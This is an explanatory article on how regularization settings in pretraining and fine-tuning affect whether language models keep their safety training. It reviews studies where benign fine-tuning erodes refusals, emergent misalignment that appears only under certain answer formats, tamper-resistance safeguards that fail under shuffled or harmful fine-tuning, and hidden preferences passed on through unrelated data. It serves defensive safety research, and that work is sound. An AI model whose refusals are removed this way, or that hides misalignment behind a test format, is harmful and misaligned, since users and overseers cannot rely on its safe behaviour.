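# How regularization choices affect whether safety training lasts in language models

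## What regularization is and how safety training can be lost

A large language model is a neural network that predicts text using its weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts. Developers usually give such models safety training, which is intended to make them refuse harmful requests and behave well in general. Regularization is anything in training, other than the data and the main objective, that favours some solutions over others. Developers mostly use it to stop a model from memorizing its examples or to keep training stable. It also limits how far the weights move, so it can affect how much of an earlier round of training remains after a later one.

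*Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (Qi, Zeng and colleagues, 2023) first showed that fine-tuning on harmless data can make a model less safe, and that the size of the loss depends on the training settings. In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a chat model from Meta, on 100 ordinary, harmless examples. Before this training, the model's attack success rate (ASR), the share of harmful test prompts that it answered unsafely, was 6.2%. The ASR was 75.4% after training that updated every weight, and 2.4% after training with LoRA, a method that adjusts only a small add-on to the weights. The two runs also used different learning rates and batch sizes, so LoRA may not account for the whole gap.

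### Pretraining and supervised fine-tuning

Building a model starts with pretraining, in which the developer trains a network with random initial weights to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) across a huge body of text. At each step, the training software computes the gradient, which is how the prediction error would change with each weight, and moves the weights slightly in the direction that lowers the error. The learning rate sets the size of the move. The batch size is the number of examples the software averages over to compute each gradient.

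The developer alone chooses the regularization at this stage. One common choice is weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly towards zero at each step. If w is a weight, g its gradient, η the learning rate and λ the decay strength, plain gradient descent with weight decay replaces w by (1 − ηλ)w − ηg. If η is 0.0003 and λ is 0.1, the decay removes 0.003% of the weight at each step, and a weight whose gradient stayed at zero would lose about 26% of its size over 10,000 steps. Weights stay large only if gradients from the data keep offsetting the decay. Another option is dropout, which switches off randomly chosen parts of the network at each training step and so tends to make the network less dependent on any single part.

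Pretraining produces a base model, which continues text instead of answering it. Given "What is the capital of France?", a base model may continue with more questions about capitals (Lambert, 2026, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*). Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) then teaches the model to answer by training it to reproduce example answers. The safety examples in SFT pair a harmful request with a refusal or another safe reply.

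SFT uses the same prediction objective as pretraining, with gentler settings. Lambert reports that OLMo 2, an open model family, used a peak learning rate of 0.0003 in pretraining and 0.00001 in SFT, thirty times smaller. The developer also decides how many epochs, or passes through the data, to run. Early stopping means ending the run before the training loss has stopped falling, or choosing a checkpoint (a saved copy of the model) from before that point.

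### Reinforcement learning and KL divergence

In reinforcement learning from human feedback, the model writes answers, a separate network called a reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. Direct preference optimization (DPO) has the same aim but uses existing pairs of better and worse answers instead of a separate reward model. Because a reward score only approximates what people want, a model trained too hard to maximize it may repeat itself, switch languages or produce nonsense. Developers therefore usually add a penalty for drifting away from an earlier copy of the model.

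The measure of drift is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which compares the probabilities that two models give to the same answers. For a new model P and a reference model Q it is the sum, over all possible answers, of P × ln(P/Q). Take a single harmful request and sort the possible answers into refusals and compliance:

| Answer | Reference model (Q) | New model (P) | P × ln(P/Q) |
|---|---|---|---|
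| Refuses | 0.98 | 0.80 | −0.16 |
| Complies | 0.02 | 0.20 | +0.46 |
| Total | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.30 |

The divergence is 0.30, and it would be zero if the two models gave identical probabilities. The compliant answers raise it because the reference model gave them very low probabilities. Swapping P and Q gives 0.15, so the order of the models matters. Real answers are long strings of tokens, and there are too many possible answers to list, so the software samples answers from the new model and averages the difference in log-probability between the two models.

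A KL penalty subtracts β times this divergence from the reward, where β is a number the developer picks. Lambert describes it as the most common form of regularization in this kind of training. With β at 0.1, the shift in the table would reduce the reward by 0.03 points. If the extra compliance earned more than 0.03 points, training would still favour it, because the penalty sets no fixed limit on drift.

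The choice of reference model also matters, because the penalty pulls the new model towards the reference model's behavior, whether or not that behavior is safe. Developers most often use the model produced by SFT, though some use a later checkpoint. Plaut (2026), in *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents*, ran two rounds of DPO, the first for safety and the second for helpfulness, and used the safety-trained model as the reference in the second. Using the original model instead would have pulled the new model back towards less safe behavior.

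Current pipelines now repeat these stages. In several 2026 recipes that Lambert describes, the developer fine-tunes a general model, trains specialist versions of it with more SFT and extensive reinforcement learning, and then uses the specialists to train one final model. Safe behaviour learned early therefore has to last through several more rounds of training before customers use the model.

### Fine-tuning after release

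Organizations keep training models after release to fit them to a particular use, add new knowledge or meet changed requirements. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) treats each round of this training as a risk to safety. Either the developer or a customer may do the training. A customer who downloads the model's weights controls every training setting, while one who works through a company's programming interface controls only the settings the company exposes.

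The training settings that OpenAI lets customers control have changed. Qi and colleagues reported that in 2023 customers could set only the number of epochs. For DPO jobs, OpenAI's *Fine Tuning* reference now lists batch size, a learning-rate multiplier, the number of epochs and β, but not weight decay or dropout.

LoRA is another choice at this stage. It freezes the original weights and trains a small correction, the product of two thin matrices. For a weight matrix with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, full fine-tuning adjusts about 16.8 million numbers. LoRA at rank 32, the setting Guo and colleagues used, adjusts 262,144, or about 1.6% as many. People often use LoRA to save memory and computing time, as Plaut did, and any effect on safety is a by-product.

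### Explicit and implicit regularization

Explicit regularization changes the training objective, typically by adding a penalty. Examples include the KL penalty and weight decay, which under plain gradient descent is equivalent to a penalty on the squared size of the weights. Implicit regularization comes from how the optimizer moves through the space of possible weights, without any change to the objective. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) lists step size, stopping time, the initial weights and sampling noise among the sources of implicit regularization.

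A small learning rate can keep a model close to its starting weights without any change to the objective. The full fine-tuning run by Guo and colleagues made five passes over 100 examples in batches of 20, for a total of 25 steps. Under Adam, a widely used optimizer, each step moves a weight by at most roughly the learning rate. At their rate of 0.00005, a weight could therefore move about 0.00125 over the whole run. A tenth of that rate would have reduced this limit to about 0.000125.

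The line between explicit and implicit regularization is blurred. Someone deliberately chooses a dropout rate, but *Estimating Implicit Regularization in Deep Learning* (2026) discusses dropout and early stopping as sources of implicit regularization. *Data augmentation instead of explicit regularization* (2018) defines implicit regularization as any regularizing effect that does not come from an explicit technique, and criticizes earlier work for using both terms ambiguously. For whether safety training lasts, the label matters less than checking both kinds, including settings such as the learning rate that do not appear in the training objective.

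The training method can have an implicit regularizing effect. Lambert describes experiments by Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal in which the amount models forgot of earlier tasks rose roughly in line with their KL divergence from the starting model (R² = 0.96, where 1 would be a perfect fit). Reinforcement learning tended to find solutions closer to the starting model than SFT did, and models trained with it forgot less at equal performance on the new task. The experiments measured earlier abilities, and refusals may not follow the same pattern.

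### Persistence, generalization and decay

A safe behaviour learned in safety training may persist or decay during later training. Whether it generalizes to situations unlike the training examples is a separate question.

Plaut measured persistence as the share of the safety gain that remains after helpfulness training, with a model trained only on helpfulness as the baseline. The experiments used ToolEmu, a set of 144 simulated tasks in which a model uses software tools and receives a safety score from 0 to 3. Suppose the helpfulness-only model scores 1.3, a model trained only on safety scores 2.5, and a model trained on safety and then helpfulness scores 2.3. Persistence is then (2.3 − 1.3) / (2.5 − 1.3), or 83%. The actual average across four open models was 84%, both at β = 0.1 and at the looser β = 0.05.

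So safety training is not always lost. Plaut argues that the KL penalty cannot explain the result, because the first round had the same kind of penalty and still changed the models far more than the second. One other possible explanation is that the helpfulness training was weak.

The same four models illustrate how safety training can fail to generalize. Their developers had already given them safety training, yet they scored only 1.39 to 1.74 for safety on ToolEmu before Plaut trained them further. They tended to act at the first opportunity. One model, asked to raise a patient's medication without being told the new dose, guessed it. *Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (2026) points to a similar case, in which reinforcement learning from human feedback produced good behaviour in chat tests but not in agentic tasks, where a model takes actions over many steps.

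Generalization can depend on small details of the training data. In *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models*, de la Fuente and Conmy (2026) trained a small model on maths answers that ended in a box, then asked it questions outside maths. It boxed 10.3% of its answers to these questions. When each training answer also said that the model always puts its final answer in a box, the figure rose to 94.5%. Adding an irrelevant sentence instead of the rule raised it from 10.3% to 62.5%, which they could not explain.

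In a different experiment, de la Fuente and Conmy found that later benign fine-tuning could erase a trained behaviour while leaving the model's general ability intact, so an ordinary capability test would have missed the loss. *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (2026) examined safety-related training placed between pretraining and SFT, and found that it generalized inconsistently and that small amounts of conflicting later data could override it. Most of those results come from a single training run per condition.

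Researchers disagree about why benign fine-tuning does this much damage. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) lists several possible explanations: safety training may mainly affect the first few tokens of an answer, it may occupy only a sparse set of weights, or the new data may resemble the safety data too closely. Another proposal is that the damage comes from a few unusual examples whose gradients conflict with safety. Guo and colleagues tested this by fine-tuning on the 100 examples with the least conflict, which reduced the damage but did not prevent it. The ASR of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct still reached 52.7%, compared with 76.2% for 100 random examples.

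A model whose safety training has decayed may still have the underlying knowledge. In the same study, after fine-tuning on 100 benign examples, ten safety examples were enough to bring the attack success rate back to 0%. Guo and colleagues conclude that the model still recognizes harmful requests and that fine-tuning disturbs the last steps that turn recognition into refusal.

The form of the safety data also matters, whatever the regularization. Zhang, Abdullah and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Becomes An Outlier*, found that models learn a stock refusal about as quickly as an arbitrary fixed sentence, and that later training easily overwrites it. Safety answers that engaged with each request lasted better, though still not well. After training on answers of this kind, 10.5% of Mistral-7B's responses were harmful. Further fine-tuning raised that to 70.1%, which was still the lowest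 final figure among the nine sets of safety answers they tried.

This makes it hard to attribute lasting safety to any one setting. A tiny learning rate will preserve refusals if it barely changes the model, but the model will also learn little of its new task. A matched comparison avoids this problem by measuring the safety of two settings at equal performance on the new task. Plasticity, which is how readily a trained model learns new behaviour in further training, also matters because a model that adapts easily may lose the old behaviour as readily as it picks up the new task.

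### Hidden settings

A regularization setting is hidden if the person training the model inherited it, left it at a software default or did not report it. Anyone who fine-tunes a released model inherits the weight decay and dropout used in its pretraining and cannot go back and change them. Defaults are just as easy to overlook. Plaut notes that β = 0.1 is the default in a widely used DPO library, and OpenAI lets users set the batch size to "auto", which leaves the choice to the company.

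According to Lambert, developers of the most complex models have not released full details of their training. If two of these models differ in how well their safety training lasts, an outside researcher may not be able to tell whether the data or the regularization caused the difference.

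## Testing whether safe behaviour lasts

To find out whether a regularization setting makes safe behaviour last, an experimenter trains copies of a model that differ only in that setting, puts each copy through the same later training and compares how much safety each one loses. The setting can belong to the safety training or to the later training. Either way, the test has five steps:

1. Measure the safety of the safety-trained model on a fixed set of prompts.
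2. Fine-tune it further on fixed data with fixed settings, saving checkpoints along the way.
3. Run the same prompts through the checkpoints.
4. Test the checkpoints in new kinds of situation, which the first set of prompts did not cover.
5. Repeat the run with several random seeds. A seed is a number that fixes the random choices in training, such as the order of the examples.

If the setting belongs to the safety training, each seed needs its own safety-training run as well.

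Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) ran a similar test in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*. They fine-tuned two small open models, Llama-3.2-1B and Mistral-7B, on two harmless instruction datasets of 14,624 examples each. They used five seeds, saved a checkpoint after each of five epochs, and tested the models on the 440 unsafe requests in the SORRY-Bench benchmark. Fine-tuning made the models less safe in every case, but by varying amounts. After four epochs on the same data with the same settings, Llama fulfilled 73% of the unsafe requests with one seed and 82% with another. Some of that difference came from randomness in generating the answers.

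As a control, Fraser and colleagues also fine-tuned Llama on its own answers to the same questions. The resulting model was much less harmful than the one trained on human-written answers, so the damage came mostly from the new content and not from fine-tuning itself. They advise changing one variable at a time, but this is difficult. For example, changing the size of the dataset while keeping the batch size and number of epochs fixed also changes the number of training steps.

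Seemingly minor details of a test can change whether a safeguard appears to last. In *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024), Qi, Wei and colleagues retested RepNoise and TAR, two safeguards designed to survive fine-tuning by someone who wants harmful answers. The original RepNoise test always presented the training examples in the same order. When the researchers shuffled the examples and ran five seeds, the worst run at two of the learning rates left the protected model about as harmful as an unprotected one. An early version of TAR, which was supposed to have removed knowledge of biological weapons, scored at chance level, about 25%, on a multiple-choice test. It scored above 45% when the researchers put the questions in the model's usual chat format and read its full answers.

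A model can pass the standard test and still misbehave in new kinds of situation. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) studied emergent misalignment, which is broad bad behaviour that appears after training on a narrow set of bad examples. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on a mixture of 20% insecure code and 80% ordinary helpful conversation. On the usual test questions, which have nothing to do with code, fewer than 0.4% of its answers were misaligned. When they asked the same questions but told the model to format its answers as a Python string, 22.3% were misaligned.

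### Matching performance on the new task

Without a matched comparison, a strong regularizer can look safe only because the model learned less. Suppose a developer fine-tunes a safety-trained model on a new task, with the safe model as the reference for a KL penalty, and tries three strengths of the penalty. The model starts at 40% accuracy on the task. The figures are hypothetical:

| Penalty strength | Task accuracy at end of run | ASR at end of run | ASR at 60% task accuracy |
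|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 70% | 20% | 10% |
| 0.1 | 66% | 9% | 5% |
| 1 | 48% | 4% | 10% |

At the end of the run, the model trained with the strongest penalty has the lowest attack success rate (ASR), but it has also learned much less of the task. The last column therefore compares the models at 60% accuracy, using earlier checkpoints for the two weaker penalties and a longer run for the strongest. At that accuracy, the model with the strongest penalty is no safer than the one with the weakest, and only the middle penalty seems to help.

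The developer should choose the matching level before looking at the safety results, or report several levels, since the ranking may depend on the level chosen. If a model never reaches the chosen accuracy, the experiment shows that the penalty blocked learning, but not whether it protects safety. Guo and colleagues reported task scores for the released model, after training on a task, and again after fine-tuning on 100 benign examples, which makes part of this check possible.

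Tests need to measure general ability, which a model can lose, as well as performance on the new task. Qi, Wei and colleagues found that a model's accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, fell from 74.4% to 4.8% after the TAR safeguard was applied. The model often gave garbled answers to harmless biology questions such as "What is microbiology?" A model in that state will do badly on a test of weapons knowledge whether or not it has lost the knowledge. The TAR model's rate of harmful answers on HEx-PHI, a benchmark of harmful requests, rose from 4.3% to 18.8%.

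*TamperBench* (2026) compares models by searching for the most damaging fine-tuning settings, with a limit on how much general ability the fine-tuning may destroy. Without the limit, the search often found settings that scored higher for harmfulness but ruined the model. In one case, Qwen3-8B lost about 41 percentage points on MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge and reasoning. *TamperTest* measures behaviour throughout the later training, which shows whether safety fell early or late, and combines the measurements into a single score.

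### What the attack success rate measures

An ASR depends on how the experimenter decides whether an answer is unsafe. The simplest method is keyword matching, which searches for stock phrases of refusal. *Retokenization Reveals the Gap Between Semantics and Behavior* (2026) used a program that checked the first 200 characters of each answer for such phrases. It missed between 7% and 30.5% of refusals, depending on how the model had been trained, and it missed the most in the models that seemed to refuse least. Part of the apparent difference between training methods therefore came from the program's errors.

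The usual alternative is a judge model, a second language model that labels each answer. In *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* (2026), Meta's safety classifier Llama Guard 3 matched human labels on 94.8% of 97 answers, and all five errors were safe answers labelled as harmful. Judges did much worse in *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), performing only slightly better than chance on average against 6,642 human labels. Most of the answers in that study came from adversarial attacks, which can produce strange text. The humans also labelled only answers that another judge had already marked as harmful, so the easy refusals were left out.

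Plainly worded test requests avoid the strange text, but later fine-tuning can still change a model's style. Eiras, Zemour and colleagues (2025), in *Know Thy Judge*, found that the share of harmful answers a judge missed could rise by up to 24 percentage points when only the style changed.

Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, give a formula for the effect of such errors. If a is the true share of unsafe answers, then on average

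measured ASR = (share of unsafe answers caught) × a + (share of safe answers wrongly flagged) × (1 − a).

In their example, two systems both give unsafe answers half the time, and the judge is 80% accurate on each. For the first system, the judge flags 76% of unsafe answers and 16% of safe ones, so the measured ASR is 46%. For the second, it flags 90% of unsafe answers and 30% of safe ones, so the measured ASR is 60% and the system looks much worse than the first, even though the two are equally safe.

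False alarms matter most when unsafe answers are rare. If 5% of answers are unsafe, a judge that catches 90% of them and wrongly flags 5% of safe ones gives a measured ASR of 9.25%. A judge that works well on one model may also do worse on another, so an experimenter comparing regularizers should check a sample of answers by hand for every setting.

The number of attempts per prompt also has to stay the same across tests. Chouldechova and colleagues point out that a prompt with a 1% chance of success on each attempt has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in 392 attempts, so an attack success rate (ASR) that counts any success cannot be compared with one based on a single answer.

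Even a perfectly measured ASR covers only responses to harmful requests, and it usually counts every compliant answer as equally bad. Fraser and colleagues asked two fine-tuned models for political insults to use on a relative, then rated the answers on a toxicity scale from 0 to 1. Both answers counted as compliant, but one was a mild remark about the economy (0.04) and the other was a string of abuse (0.90).

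In tests of general conduct, a model answers harmless questions and a judge scores the answers. The rate of misaligned answers depends on the cut-off score used to classify them. *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion* (2026) tried cut-offs from 50 to 90 and found that the choice changed the rates but not the pattern before and after fine-tuning.

A model that refuses everything would have an ASR of zero but be useless. Experimenters therefore also measure over-refusal, the share of harmless requests that a model turns down. They often use XSTest, a set of safe prompts that look unsafe. Measuring over-refusal requires a different method from measuring ASR. In *Refuse without Refusal* (2026), a judge built for over-refusal agreed closely with humans (a kappa of 0.81, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance), while the judge built for harmful requests reached only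 0.48 on the same task. *Beyond Shallow Alignment* (2026) uses Llama Guard 3 for ASR but keyword matching for over-refusal, because Llama Guard usually undercounted refusals by fine-tuned models.

### Response length and data format

Two 2026 studies of emergent misalignment found that surface features of the training data can produce effects that look like changes in how well behaviour lasts. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) paired each of 6,000 financial questions with a safe answer and a risky one. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct with LoRA on the risky answers, then the safe ones, then the risky ones again. During training, they asked the model eight harmless questions, 50 times each. They counted an answer as misaligned if a judge scored it below 30 out of 100 for alignment and above 50 for coherence.

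Rao and colleagues found that the model's rapid recovery depended largely on the safe answers being much longer than the risky ones. With these longer answers, misalignment fell sharply within about 40 safe examples and stayed low even when the risky training resumed. When they matched the lengths, the rapid recovery largely disappeared and risky training could misalign the model again. A longer answer gives the model more tokens to learn from, so 40 long examples may amount to more training than 40 short ones. The study used only one base model, so the size of the effect in other models is uncertain.

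Crediting the lasting recovery to a regularizer would have been a mistake. Rao and colleagues also ran StrongREJECT, a benchmark of harmful requests, and saw no strong sign of misalignment, so testing refusals alone would have missed most of the bad behaviour.

Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, changed the format of the training data but kept its content. They rewrote bad medical advice as code; for example, a question about who can donate blood became a function for the model to complete. They also rewrote unpopular aesthetic preferences as code, and insecure code as advice. In every model and dataset they tested, the code version caused less misalignment than the advice version, by 52.5% on average.

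One likely reason is that the test questions are conversational and so resemble advice more than code. Li and colleagues tested this idea with 822 prompts from real chatbot users, across 12 combinations of model and training data. Before fine-tuning, they measured how far the model's internal representation of each prompt was from its representation of the training data. After fine-tuning, the models gave more harmful answers to prompts closer to the training data, with an average correlation of −0.73 between distance and harmfulness. However, the scores were averaged over groups of up to 20 prompts, which tends to strengthen a correlation, and the judge's scores correlated only about 0.60 with human scores.

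These results fit what Dubiński and colleagues found with the Python format. A low misalignment rate after training on code may only mean that the test questions don't look like code. A comparison of regularizers should use the same format and answer length in the later training data for every setting, and include some test prompts that resemble that data.

### How many prompts and how many seeds

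In the hypothetical experiment, the middle penalty had an ASR of 5% at equal task accuracy, against 10% for the other two. To tell two true rates p₁ and p₂ apart, each setting needs about this many prompts:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The 1.96 corresponds to the usual 5% significance level, and the 0.84 to 80% power, which means an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it is real. For rates of 5% and 10%, this gives 7.85 × 0.1375 / 0.0025, or about 430 prompts per setting. The 440 requests in SORRY-Bench are just enough. Telling 5% from 7% would take about 2,200 prompts per setting.

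Three regularization strengths give three pairwise comparisons, and a standard correction for multiple comparisons raises the number of prompts needed from 430 to about 580. Testing every setting on the same prompts and comparing the results prompt by prompt usually lowers this number.

A model's answers to the same prompt can also vary. According to *The Instability of Safety* (2025), judging a prompt from a single answer misclassifies 7.6% of prompts. Sampling several answers per prompt reduces this error.

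The formula treats each setting as a single trained model, but another run with the same setting would produce a somewhat different model. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), the choice of questions on a 1,000-question accuracy benchmark gave an error of ±3.4 percentage points, and variation between training runs was about twice as large. The choice of seed can also reverse a ranking. *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* (2026) compared RepNoise with another safeguard, BECON, after harmful fine-tuning with three seeds. RepNoise's harmfulness scores were 15.74, 44.35 and 36.91, and BECON's were 27.47, 24.61 and 24.57. RepNoise did better on the first seed, but BECON did better on the other two and on average. Some studies, such as *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026), report results separately for each model and seed.

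Suppose that runs differing only in their seed have true ASRs with a standard deviation of 3 percentage points. This is a plausible figure, since the nine-point spread that Fraser and colleagues saw across five seeds, their most extreme case, corresponds to about 4. The table gives the standard error, or typical random error, of the measured gap between a 5% setting and a 10% setting:

| Runs per setting | Prompts per run | Standard error of the gap (percentage points) |
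|---|---|---|
| 1 | 430 | 4.6 |
| 1 | 10,000 | 4.3 |
| 5 | 86 | 2.6 |
| 5 | 430 | 2.1 |
| 8 | 430 | 1.6 |

With one run per setting, increasing the number of prompts from 430 to 10,000 barely improves the comparison, because the extra prompts only make the measurements of the same two models more precise. Spreading the original 430 prompts over five runs helps far more. For 80% power to detect a five-point gap, the standard error must be about 1.8 points. That takes seven runs per setting with 430 prompts each, or eight after allowing for the uncertainty in estimating the variation between runs from so few of them. Testing three penalty strengths would therefore take about 24 fine-tuning runs. Fraser and colleagues note that researchers usually run such experiments only once because of the computing required.

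## Setting weight decay in pretraining and fine-tuning

Weight decay removes most of the weights' starting values over a long pretraining run, but almost nothing over an ordinary fine-tuning run. Any effect on safety training therefore probably comes mainly from pretraining, where stronger decay tends to produce a model that learns more readily later, including from safety examples. No published study appears to have tested whether stronger decay also changes how much safety training survives further training.

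### How AdamW applies weight decay

Developers commonly pretrain language models with AdamW, a version of the Adam optimizer that applies weight decay as a separate operation. At step t it updates each weight w as follows:

w_t = (1 − ηλ) w_{t−1} − η m_t / (√v_t + ε)

As before, η is the learning rate and λ is the decay strength. m_t is a running average of recent gradients, v_t is a running average of their squares, and ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. Dividing by √v_t keeps Adam's steps close to η in size, but the decay term is not divided by it. If a developer instead added a penalty on the squared weights to the training objective, Adam would rescale the penalty too, and the same λ would have a different effect.

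With the gradient term at zero, the share of a weight left after T steps is (1 − ηλ)^T, which is very close to e^(−ηλT) because ηλ is tiny. The weight falls to about 37% of its starting size after 1/(ηλ) steps, and this number is the time scale of the decay. The table works it out for four runs with a constant learning rate and a decay of 0.1, a common default:

| Run | Learning rate | Steps | Time scale (steps) | Share of weight left |
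|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 0.0003 | 100,000 | 33,000 | 5% |
| Continued pretraining | 0.0001 | 20,000 | 100,000 | 82% |
| Fine-tuning | 0.00002 | 1,000 | 500,000 | 99.8% |
| Very short fine-tuning | 0.00005 | 25 | 200,000 | 99.99% |

The learning rate usually falls during a run, which weakens the decay. If it fell smoothly from 0.0003 to a tenth of that during the pretraining run, it would average about 0.000165, and 19% of the weight would remain instead of 5%.

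In real training the gradient term is not zero. *How to set AdamW's weight decay* (Wang and Aitchison, 2024) shows that each weight is then a moving average of past updates, in which an update made k steps ago counts e^(−k/τ) as much as the latest one, where τ is the time scale. The 5% in the table is therefore how much the earliest updates still contribute directly at the end of pretraining. Later updates keep restoring whatever the data still support, so the model has not lost 95% of its ability. If shrinking all of a network's weights by the same factor leaves its output unchanged, only the balance between old and new updates matters. Real language models have this property only in part.

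The same λ can be strong in one run and negligible in another. Wang and Aitchison trained two kinds of image classifier and a 124-million-parameter language model on datasets of different sizes. Weight decay's best time scale, measured in epochs, stayed roughly constant, so the best λ fell as the dataset grew. If 1,000 steps make three epochs in the table's fine-tuning run, a λ of 0.1 has a time scale of 1,500 epochs.

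In ordinary fine-tuning, a decay of 0.1 barely shrinks the weights. Over the 1,000 steps, it would take 0.00004 off a weight of 0.02, while Adam's gradient steps could move the same weight by up to about 0.02, which is 500 times as far. Guo and colleagues found that Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct answered most harmful requests after a full fine-tuning run with the length and learning rate in the last row of the table. Even a decay of 0.1 would shrink the weights by only about 0.01% in such a run, so the gradient updates must have caused nearly all the damage to the model's safety training.

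For the time scale of weight decay to match the length of a 1,000-step fine-tuning run at a learning rate of 0.00002, λ would have to be 50, or 500 times the usual value. Consistent with this, Kotha and Liang (2026) tuned weight decay during fine-tuning in *Replaying pre-training data improves fine-tuning* and saw only a minimal, noisy effect on the new task's loss, though they did not measure safety.

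### What the weights shrink towards

In full fine-tuning, weight decay pulls each weight towards zero, which is unrelated to the model's behaviour before fine-tuning. In LoRA, the decay acts only on the two thin matrices that make up the correction. As they shrink, the correction fades and the model moves back towards the original. A developer who wants the same pull in full fine-tuning can use L2-SP (SP stands for "starting point"), which applies the decay to each weight's distance from its starting value. If w₀ is the starting value, the decay multiplies w − w₀ by 1 − ηλ at each step.

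Suppose a weight starts at 0.50 and fine-tuning moves it to 0.48. The table shows where the weight would end up if enough decay followed to remove 10% of whatever the decay acts on, with no further gradient updates:

| Method | What shrinks by 10% | Pulled towards | Weight afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning with ordinary decay | The weight, 0.48 | Zero | 0.432 |
| LoRA with decay | Both matrices of the correction | The original model | 0.4838 |
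| L2-SP | The distance, −0.02 | The starting weights | 0.482 |

Ordinary decay moves the weight further from its original value, and the other two methods bring it back. LoRA's correction shrinks by 19% because it is the product of two matrices that each shrink by 10%. People also tend to use higher learning rates for LoRA than for full fine-tuning, which strengthens the decay. At a learning rate of 0.0002, a weight decay of 0.1 removes about 4% of the correction over 1,000 steps.

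Whether this pull helps safety depends on which model training started from. If a customer fine-tunes a safety-trained model with LoRA or L2-SP, the decay pulls it towards the safe weights. If a developer uses these methods for the safety training, the decay pulls the model back towards its state before that training, which works against the refusals. Someone who adds a second LoRA correction for a new task should therefore exclude the safety correction from the decay, for example by merging it into the fixed weights first.

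L2-SP comes from research on image classifiers. In *Explicit Inductive Bias for Transfer Learning with Convolutional Networks*, Li, Grandvalet and Davoine (2018) found it much more effective than ordinary weight decay for fine-tuning a trained classifier on a new task, and it still helped with early stopping. They recommended it as the standard baseline for such fine-tuning. They compared performance on the new task and did not test refusals or language models.

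A model's behaviour can change even when its weights stay close to the original. In *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 10,000 number sequences that contained nothing about animals, written by a copy of the same model that had been told to love cats. With rank-128 LoRA, the fine-tuned model named the cat as its favourite animal 0% of the time without a penalty and 78% of the time with weight decay on the LoRA matrices.

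Feng and colleagues used decay strengths of 10, 100 and 1,000 at learning rates of 0.00005 and 0.0002, which correspond to time scales between 5 and 2,000 steps. Their runs lasted about 450 steps, so the decay was strong enough to matter. It reduced the number of effective directions in the change to each weight matrix from about 37 to 1.4. They suggest that regularization favours simple changes, such as a new preference, over more complex ones, such as memorizing thousands of number sequences.

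The reported result is for the decay strength and learning rate that transferred the preference most strongly, so it shows how large a penalty's effect can be rather than its usual size. L2-SP had a much smaller effect. In a related test with full fine-tuning of Gemma-3-4B, L2-SP raised a hidden preference for Catholicism from 14% to 21%.

Unlike a liking for cats, the loss of refusals is a safety failure, but it may also be a simple change. Guo and colleagues attribute it to disruption of a mechanism near the model's output that is low-rank, meaning it uses only a few directions in the weights. If they are right, a penalty could limit how far the weights move and still allow the few changes that stop the model refusing.

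### Forgetting during pretraining

Pretraining runs long enough for weight decay to take effect, and the decay speeds up forgetting. In *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?*, Bordt, Srinivas and colleagues (2024) mixed benchmark questions into the training text of a language model with 124 million parameters, repeating some of them 144 times. They then continued training on clean text at four decay strengths and measured how long the model kept its advantage on the questions it had seen. Forgetting took roughly 120 steps at the strongest decay and roughly 62,500 steps at a decay of 0.1.

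In all four runs, the model forgot faster than the decay formula alone would predict, and it also forgot without decay. The formula therefore seems to give a minimum rate of forgetting, and a small ηλ does not protect what a model has learned. This fits the fine-tuning results, where refusals can disappear while the weights barely shrink.

Bordt and colleagues applied the formula to larger models whose training settings they knew or could guess. By the end of pretraining, the direct contribution of the first 40% of training had decayed to zero in OLMo-7B. In Llama 3 405B, the same was true of the first 10%, if Meta used a weight decay of 0.1. Early text can still have an indirect influence, because it affects later updates to the weights.

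When the later training repeated the same 100 million tokens instead of using new text, the model never completely forgot the questions. It also remembered questions better when they were spread evenly through training than when they were concentrated at the start or even at the end. A developer who includes safety-related documents in pretraining might therefore do better to spread them through the run than to place them all early. This is a guess, since the experiments tested memory for particular questions and refusal is a general habit.

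Safety training normally comes after pretraining, when the learning rate is low and the runs are short, so weight decay erodes it very little. The exception is long continued pretraining of a model that has already had safety training, as in the second row of the first table, where decay alone removes 18% of each weight.

### Weight decay and later learning

*Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity* (Han, Bordt and colleagues, 2026) is the most thorough study of how weight decay in pretraining affects later training. Han, Bordt and colleagues pretrained models with the Llama-2 and OLMo-2 designs, changing only the weight decay. They tried ten settings between 0 and 10 for the smaller Llama-2 models, and three or four settings up to 1.0 for the runs that needed the most compute. They then fine-tuned the models on six sets of reasoning problems, including maths, medicine and reading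 comprehension, and measured plasticity as performance on those tasks afterwards.

| Model | Pretraining tokens per parameter | Decay with lowest pretraining loss | Decay with best results after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2, 0.5 billion parameters | 20 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Llama-2, 1 billion | 20 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Llama-2, 4 billion | 20 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| OLMo-2, 1.5 billion | 20 | 0.6 | 1.0 |
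| OLMo-2, 1.5 billion | 140 | 0.1 | 0.3 |

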